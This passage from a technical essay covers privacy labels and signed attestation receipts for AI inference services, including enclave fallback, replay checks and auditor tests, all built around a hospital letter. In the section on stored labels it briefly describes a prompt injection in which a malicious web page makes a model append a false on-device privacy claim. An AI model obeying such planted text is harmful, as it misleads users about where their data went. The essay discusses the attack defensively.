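The modes also describe models, not individual requests. Venice's E2EE label means that a model can accept encrypted prompts, but the app still has to fetch the attestation, check it and encrypt the text. Venice also turns off web search, memory and some other features in this mode because they need plaintext outside the enclave. A user who wants a web search therefore has to give up some protection, and should know this before sending the request.

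Brave puts its label in the chat itself. Its *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes a test version of the browser in which users could choose a DeepSeek model marked "Verifiably Private with NEAR AI TEE". NEAR AI is the company that supplies the enclave. Brave checks the enclave's attestation and then shows a green mark. Users have to trust Brave's result, though Brave plans to move the check closer to them so that they can confirm it in the browser.

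Cohere shows a verification badge for each Encrypted vault, and one of its tools also returns an attestation certificate with every answer, but the badge doesn't show whether Cohere could read a particular request. Customers normally run a program on their own side that checks the enclave and encrypts each request for it. *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* describes an option, meant for demonstrations, in which Cohere runs that program itself. The option is off by default, and the customer adds one line to a request to use it. Cohere warns that this "changes the security model", because the customer then has to trust Cohere with the text. The vault, its software and its attestation stay the same and the badge remains valid, so only a label on the request itself would show which protection it had.

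### A model label

The label below shows one line beside the answer and more details when tapped. CloudCo is a fictional operator.

| How the service handled the request | Line beside the answer | Details |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | "This device processed your text and did not send it to a server." | "Anyone who controls this device could still read it." |
| Enclave | "CloudCo's server processed your text in readable form, inside hardware designed to keep CloudCo's staff out." | "This device checked the server before sending. A flaw, or someone with physical access to the server, could expose the text. Hardware: Intel and NVIDIA. Software: version 41, 3 December 2026." |
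| Homomorphic encryption | "CloudCo's server processed your text without decrypting it. Only this device has the key." | "CloudCo could see when you sent the request and roughly how long it was. The encryption does not prove that CloudCo ran the right model." |
| Unprotected | "CloudCo's server processed your text in readable form. CloudCo's staff could read it." | "CloudCo promises to delete the text within 30 days. No technical barrier enforces this." |

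The lines avoid "secure", "private" and "encrypted", and each makes clear whether the server had readable text. The enclave line is the longest because it has to include both the fact that the server had readable text and an explanation of what protected it.

Some requests need different wording. If the provider checked the enclave but the user's device did not, the line should begin "CloudCo reports that". If the provider received the letter in plaintext before passing it to an enclave, as Venice does in its TEE mode, the line has to name the provider as someone who could read the letter. If the model searched the web, the label needs a second line giving the search company's name and the text of the query, because the diagnosis may have gone out in the search even if the letter's summary stayed in the enclave.

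Apple's software probably has most of what it needs for such a label. The user's device already chooses between local and cloud processing and checks each server's attestation. Since Apple's and Google's servers use different hardware, the attestation should also show which kind the device is contacting. A provider that routes requests on its own servers would have to send this information to the device, and the user would need signed evidence that it was true.

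A label that appears after the answer comes too late to protect the letter. The timing matters most when a service uses a *fallback*, meaning that it handles a request with weaker protection because the stronger one is unavailable. If the enclave is down, the service should keep the letter on the doctor's device and ask before sending it to an ordinary server. Cohere's client-side program takes the strictest approach and refuses the connection if attestation fails. A service doesn't need to ask before moving a request to stronger protection, such as from an enclave to the device.

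### Overload, false confidence and attackers

One fair objection to putting a line under every answer is that many people who already click through cookie banners won't read it. The evidence on how people react to such information is also discouraging. On a MacRumors forum, a user called Sheepish-Lord read the warning that Apple's report might include personal messages and took the report for surveillance. Another user had to explain that the device creates the report locally and that it exists for transparency. This is only one anecdote, and the poll about empty reports didn't test understanding. Brave and Venice describe their labels without mentioning any tests of whether users understand them.

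The objection is a good reason to keep the line short and to interrupt people only when protection is about to drop. It's also a reason to have software check the label, which may be more reliable than expecting people to read it. A hospital could set a rule once, such as "never send text to a server that can read it outside an enclave", and let the software enforce it on every request. This only works if each request carries accurate information about its handling.

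False confidence is a more serious worry, because a doctor who sees a green mark may decide that the service is safe in every respect, including the accuracy of the summary. Brave encourages this by writing that attestation gives "absolute assurance" and that no one can see the user's data, but the attacks on enclaves make both claims untenable. A label should avoid colours that suggest approval and include what could still go wrong. Some users will still overestimate the protection, and a provider should find out how many. It could show the four lines to a few hundred people and ask whether a CloudCo technician could read the text in each case. If most people get the enclave line wrong, the provider should revise the wording.

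But false confidence doesn't justify going back to one claim for the whole service, because a reassuring sentence on a company's website creates the same confidence about every request, including the unprotected ones.

Labels could also help attackers, but not much if the provider designs them carefully. The operator already knows how it routed a request, and someone watching the network can often see which company's servers the device contacted. Attestation evidence already reveals the processor type and firmware version to anyone who connects. The label should leave out the identity of the individual machine, because an attacker who broke into one server could use it to learn whose letters that server had handled.

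Stored labels are a bigger risk. A week's list of cloud requests, with their text, would be valuable to anyone who got hold of the doctor's laptop, and Apple's report can include that text. A label history needs only the time, the type of protection and the software version. The app must also show the label outside the area where the model writes. Otherwise a malicious web page could instruct the model to end its answer with "This device processed your text and did not send it to a server."

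Attackers gain more when a service doesn't label which protection each request had. Someone who can block the connection to the enclave could force every request onto an ordinary server, and if the service doesn't tell the doctor about the switch, the doctor will keep pasting in letters.

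## Backing the label with a signed receipt

A service could silently move letters to an ordinary server and keep showing the enclave label. The doctor's device needs evidence about the particular summary on the screen before it shows that label, and attestation doesn't usually provide that evidence.

Most services attest a machine when it starts or when a user connects, then rely on that one check for many requests. Gu and colleagues, who built TLSLatch, point out that Apple's PCC nodes replace their decryption keys periodically, not for each request. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) addresses the same gap in AI agents that call tools on remote servers, where a server can pass attestation and then change before the agent sends something sensitive. It gives the agent short-lived permissions and requires recent evidence before each call. Without this requirement, attackers could reuse old results in tests,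 but the full system blocked all 190 attacks it was meant to block.

An encrypted connection to the enclave assures the device that the summary came from the enclave. But both ends hold the same encryption keys, so the device could have forged a recording of the conversation, and the hospital can't use one to convince a patient or an auditor later. A *receipt* is a signed, machine-checkable record that ties a request and its response to evidence of how the service processed them. If only the enclave holds the signing key, anyone can check the receipt after the connection has closed.

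### What the receipt contains

The hardware can sign every answer itself, as in Jin and colleagues' guardrail system, where each attestation took about 98 ms to generate and 5 ms to check. Duddu and He (2026) use a faster method in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The enclave creates a signing key in its own memory, the hardware attests that key once, and the enclave then uses it to sign a record for each request. When their system answered questions about a document, hardware attestation added 0.07–0.13% to the running time, and signing with the in-enclave key added 0.003–0.005%.

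As with any launch measurement, these signatures don't reveal a break-in after the enclave starts, so a service should restart its enclaves and replace their keys often, perhaps daily.

Here is a possible receipt for the discharge letter, again with invented four-character hashes. The enclave has put the hash of its signing key, 9d03, in the manifest that the processor's report covers.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
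|---|---|---|
| Request hash | 8c15 | Identifies the letter without containing it |
| Response hash | b7e2 | Identifies the complete summary |
| Model digest | 40fa | Identifies the weights |
| Measurement | 2f9b | Identifies the serving software |
| Firmware status | Processor version 24; GPU in confidential mode | Lets the hospital find affected receipts if a flaw emerges |
| Nonce | 52e0 | Shows that the receipt is new |
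| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:05 | Dates the request |
| Protection | Enclave; no outside services | Supplies the label |
| Fallback | None | Records any switch to another server |
| Signature | By key 9d03 | Covers every other field |

Calculating the model digest adds time only at start-up. It took Duddu and He about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The GPU entry needs its own evidence. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a receipt containing the model's identity, details of the attestation, and hashes of the input and output. The format, *AIR v1* (2026), covers only the processor, and its specification forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a way to cover the GPU too. The measured configuration includes a program that checks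 the GPU, and the serving software starts only if the check succeeds. A user who trusts the measured software can then rely on its GPU check.

The two content hashes can reveal the text they are supposed to hide. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, note that an observer who has narrowed a request down to a few candidates can hash each one and see which matches. For example, someone who knows everything in the hospital's letter except the diagnosis could try every diagnosis on a list. To prevent this, the device should generate a random *salt*, send it inside the encrypted request and leave it out of the receipt. The enclave hashes the salt together with the letter, and again with the summary, so nobody can test a guess without the salt.

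### Checking the receipt

When the summary arrives, the device does the following:

1. It finds 9d03 in the attestation that it verified before sending the letter.
2. It checks the signature with that key.
3. It confirms that 52e0 is the nonce it chose for this request.
4. It hashes the salt with the letter it sent and with the summary it received, and compares the results with 8c15 and b7e2.
5. It checks the model, software and firmware against the hospital's approved list.
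6. It compares the protection and fallback fields with the hospital's rules.

If a program between the enclave and the device has removed the penicillin allergy, the summary's hash changes to, say, 1ac9, and step 4 fails. If no valid receipt arrives, the device shows the label for an unprotected request. An ordinary server can't produce the enclave's signature, so an operator that switches to one automatically loses the better label.

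A receipt can't prove that nobody else got a copy of the request. The enclave could sign a valid receipt even if the request passed through the provider's systems in plaintext before reaching it. The device therefore has to combine the receipt with its own record of how it sent the request.

### Signing across intermediaries

Receipts have to work even when another company relays requests between the user and the model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

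AEX adds a signed object to an ordinary API response and leaves the rest unchanged. The object contains a hash of the user's request and a hash of the output. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the request, for example by adding a hospital's standing instructions, it signs another receipt linking the old hash to the new one. These links must form an unbroken chain from the user's request to the one the service executed. Intermediaries that change the output sign similar receipts.

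For an answer that arrives in pieces, AEX starts from the request's hash and adds each piece in turn:

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) || H_i)

H_i is a hash of piece *i* and its position. Removing or reordering pieces changes the last value, which the service signs. The device can therefore tell a complete summary from one cut off before the line about allergies. Guan tested a prototype against a simulated provider, and all 100 timed runs verified correctly. The median checking time was below 1.5 ms in each of the five scenarios.

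An AEX receipt is evidence of integrity only if you trust whoever signs it. An ordinary server that logs every letter can issue a valid receipt, so the receipt supports an enclave label only if the signing key belongs to an attested enclave. Guan suggests this arrangement as an option. The receipt also doesn't prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt.

If a user marks the attestation as required, a service that can't supply one should return an error. That prevents a silent downgrade, but the service has already received the letter by then. Guan also recommends a random nonce to make requests harder to guess. A secret salt gives better protection, because AEX prints the nonce in the receipt and anyone who obtains the receipt can include the nonce in their guesses.

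### Evidence packages and a replay that passed

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from an action evidence package, a signed log of what an AI agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes the log, so a valid signature doesn't show that the software was genuine. Sokolov therefore hashes the outcome with a fresh nonce and puts the result in a quote signed by a TPM, the security chip described earlier. The two-part verdict labels the action authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the machine *attested*, *contested* (its measurements don't match) or *expired* (the evidence or something it relies on is out of date).

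Sokolov tried this on a TPM emulated in software:

| What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The digest standing in for the model | Contested |
| The nonce, while replaying the old quote | Expired |
| The outcome, while keeping the old quote | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the components work together, but not that a real machine would resist attack, because it used a software TPM, a made-up log, a digest in place of model weights, and a simple stand-in for the verifier. Even on real hardware, the package would not establish confidentiality, since Sokolov deals only with integrity and freshness.

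In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), Sokolov replaced the stand-in with Veraison, an established open-source verifier. Veraison detected a changed outcome and a single altered byte, but it accepted a replayed quote. Its result included the current session's nonce, which made the evidence look fresh, but this part of the software never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. Sokolov examined five schemes and found that both TPM schemes lacked this check, while the other three, including the one for AMD SEV-SNP, had it. After Sokolov added the check, Veraison accepted the same quote in its original session and rejected it in a new one.

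A nonce in a receipt proves nothing until the device compares it with the nonce it sent.

The follow-up experiment is also a less convincing model for summaries because Sokolov loaded the expected outcome's hash into Veraison beforehand, as part of the reference value. Nobody knows a summary's hash before the model writes it, so a service would do better to put the outcome in the signed data, as in the original experiment.

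### The Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He ran whole models in an enclave on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. Their enclave signs a hash of the weights and a hash of each private input. It then signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the output and the earlier records. Changing the model or an input would invalidate the final record.

A second model checks each output for private details, and a third rewrites the output if necessary. The enclave signs a separate record for each step. As with the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, these records show only that the checks ran. In the worst test case, the checking model caught only 75% of the outputs that contained a leak.

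Duddu and He leave side channels out of scope, so a valid record doesn't rule out the attacks on tokenizers described earlier. An observer who can guess a private value can also confirm it from its hash, although Duddu and He write that these hashes reveal nothing about the values. One of their examples is a set of two prescribed drugs. A list of 2,000 drugs contains about two million such pairs, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds. They mention salts for batches of records, but don't include one in their description of the input hash.

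### A different record for homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the doctor's device sends only ciphertext, so it can write the confidentiality part of the record without help from the server. The server can't sign a hash of the letter or the summary because it never has either in readable form.

The device has no information about how the server produced the result. *HE-OFT* (2026) considers several users who fine-tune a model together, each holding part of the decryption key. A malicious server can replace the proper result with a ciphertext of its choosing, such as part of the finished model. The paper proves that the users can't decide whether to refuse a ciphertext based on its contents, so the paper's security argument has to assume an honest server. A doctor with the whole key can at least read the result, but a plausible summary could still come from the wrong model.

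The record should therefore list the encryption scheme and its settings, the time, hashes of the ciphertexts sent and received, and a separate entry for correctness, which would normally be "not checked". These hashes need no salt, because encryption is random and the same letter gives a different ciphertext each time. The server can sign the pair of hashes so that it can't later deny returning that result.

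*Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that could improve the correctness entry: authentication tags that the server carries through the computation, and zero-knowledge proofs. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) aims to make verifiable computation more efficient for CKKS. For now, a service that labels an encrypted summary from a large model "verified" is probably overstating what it checked.

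### Refuse or ask before falling back

The rule against silent fallback stops an attacker from forcing weaker protection by blocking the enclave. Wang and Tian show how to enforce such a rule when a gateway chooses among several model providers. The user's device sends a contract that lists where a request may start, which alternatives are allowed, and which failures permit a switch. Suppose the contract requires server A first and allows B only after a temporary failure at A. The device accepts an answer from B if A timed out, but rejects it if the gateway never tried A or if A failed for a reason the contract doesn't list. Software in an enclave applies the contract and signs the complete route. It switches servers only before an answer begins to appear, so each answer comes from a single server. The prototype handled 30 live requests, but those had only one permitted route, and Wang and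 Tian tested switching only in a controlled setting.

The contract has a weakness if B offers less protection than A. An attacker can delay the network until A times out, and the contract then authorises the switch to B. The contract should allow automatic switching only between servers with equal protection, and only the doctor should be able to approve a weaker one. Wang and Tian leave the model provider outside the protected area, so a signed route shows which provider received the letter in plaintext but doesn't stop that provider from reading it.

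### Label a chain by its weakest step

Suppose a service searches medical guidelines under homomorphic encryption, writes the summary in an enclave and sends one query to an ordinary web search company. A label that said only "homomorphic encryption" would hide the web search. The label should describe the step that exposed the most, and the receipt should list every step. If two steps expose different things to different companies, it can be hard to decide which exposed more, so the label should name every company that could have read the data.

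Each step's receipt can include the hash of the previous step's output, which makes a swapped result detectable. A missing step is harder to detect, because the measured software has to record every outgoing request and somebody has to inspect the code to confirm that it does. Bicakci, whose attested records for grant applications each cover one evaluation, leaves joining several stages to future work.

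### Keep receipts from becoming a tracking record

Together, a doctor's receipts show when they worked, how often they used the service and perhaps which patients they saw. In Wang and Tian's design, the gateway stores records containing the route, token counts, charge and content hashes. An enclave that summarises letters should encrypt each receipt for the user's device, so the operator doesn't collect them. It should also use the same signing key for many users, because a separate key for each user would link that user's requests.

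The device can keep the receipt without the letter and delete both after a fixed period. It can also delete the salt early, after which neither the hospital nor a thief can prove which letter a receipt belongs to.

### Re-grade receipts after a break

A receipt from last year may depend on a processor key that someone has since stolen, or on firmware with a flaw that nobody knew about at the time. If the label never changes, the hospital will go on believing that the letter was safe. Wang and Tian keep old records tied to the policies and prices in force when the service signed them. That is sensible for a bill, but a security label should show an updated grade beside the original.

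The new grade depends partly on whether the hospital can prove the receipt's date. Someone with a stolen attestation key can forge a receipt and write any time on it. Bicakci's records include a timestamp from an outside authority, which shows that the record existed by then. Suppose the attacker steals the key on 20 December:

| Receipt | What the hospital learns later | New grade |
|---|---|---|
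| 3 December, outside timestamp | Key stolen on 20 December | Unchanged, because the receipt existed before the theft |
| 3 December, enclave's own clock | Key stolen on 20 December | Unproven, because a forger could have written the date |
| 22 December, outside timestamp | Key stolen on 20 December | Unproven |
| 3 December, outside timestamp | The firmware already had a flaw that exposed memory | The operator may have read the letter |

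If nobody knows when the key was stolen, every receipt that depends on it becomes unproven. Homomorphic records need a stricter rule because the operator may have kept the ciphertext and could decrypt it if someone breaks the encryption scheme, whatever the date of the record.

An authority can timestamp many receipts at once. Duddu and He combine many records in a Merkle tree and attest only its root. A timestamp on the root would cover the whole batch, and the authority would learn nothing about individual requests.

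### Graded results at the IETF

The IETF is standardising a common vocabulary for such grades. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, let a verifier judge different aspects of a machine separately, such as its programs and its configuration. As Sokolov explains, each aspect falls into one of four tiers:

- *None:* the verifier makes no judgement.
- *Affirming:* the evidence supports trust.
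- *Warning:* something needs attention.
- *Contraindicated:* the evidence counts against trust.

A hospital could show the enclave label for an affirming result, ask the doctor about a warning, and refuse to send anything if the result is contraindicated. It still has to handle expiry separately, because no tier identifies a result that was once good but has expired.

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message that carries these grades. The message also contains details of how the verifier reached them, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision. If a policy turned out to be wrong, the hospital could use these details to find the old results that depended on it and re-grade them.

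Software doesn't yet apply the tiers consistently. When Sokolov swapped the outcome, Veraison scored the machine's programs at 33, in the warning range of 32 to 95, but marked the overall result contraindicated. A device that read only the score would ask the doctor, while one that read the overall result would refuse.

Both documents are working-group drafts from May 2026. Voit and colleagues' version was set to expire on 19 November, and the IETF listed Fossati and colleagues' draft as waiting for another document. Tsyrulnikov's receipt is at an earlier stage, as an individual submission, and provides evidence that a verifier must still judge. *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a simpler receipt in which the issuer signs a hash of the request and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature offline. The issuer can't easily deny the record later, but as with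 AEX, a valid signature doesn't show that an enclave was involved.

### Tests for an auditor

An auditor can check labels by causing the failures they are supposed to reveal. Each test letter should use an invented patient with a unique name, so the auditor can search for it afterwards.

| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Block the connection to the enclave | The device refuses or asks, and the letter doesn't leave |
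| Approve the fallback, then send the letter | The label changes to unprotected |
| Replay yesterday's receipt with today's summary | The device rejects it |
| Change one character of the summary | The device rejects it |
| Cut the connection halfway through the answer | The device marks the summary as incomplete |
| Switch off the GPU's confidential mode | The service refuses to start, or the device refuses to send |
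| Ask a question that needs a web search | The label names the search company and includes the query |
| Return a valid ciphertext from the wrong model | The label still describes correctness as unchecked |
| Mark a test processor's key as stolen | The labels on its old receipts change |

For the web search test, the auditor needs to see what left the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a test of this kind. An outside receiver captured the requests the system sent, and the researchers found that their contents matched the declarations shown to the user.

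In the outage test, besides disconnecting the enclave cleanly, the auditor should slow it until requests time out, overload it, and make its attestation fail while the server keeps running, because different code may handle each case.

Blocking the enclave triggers a service's silent fallback on the first request. An auditor who relies on ordinary traffic needs many more. If the service falls back on one request in 1,000, the auditor has to send about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one fallback, and then has to recognise it.
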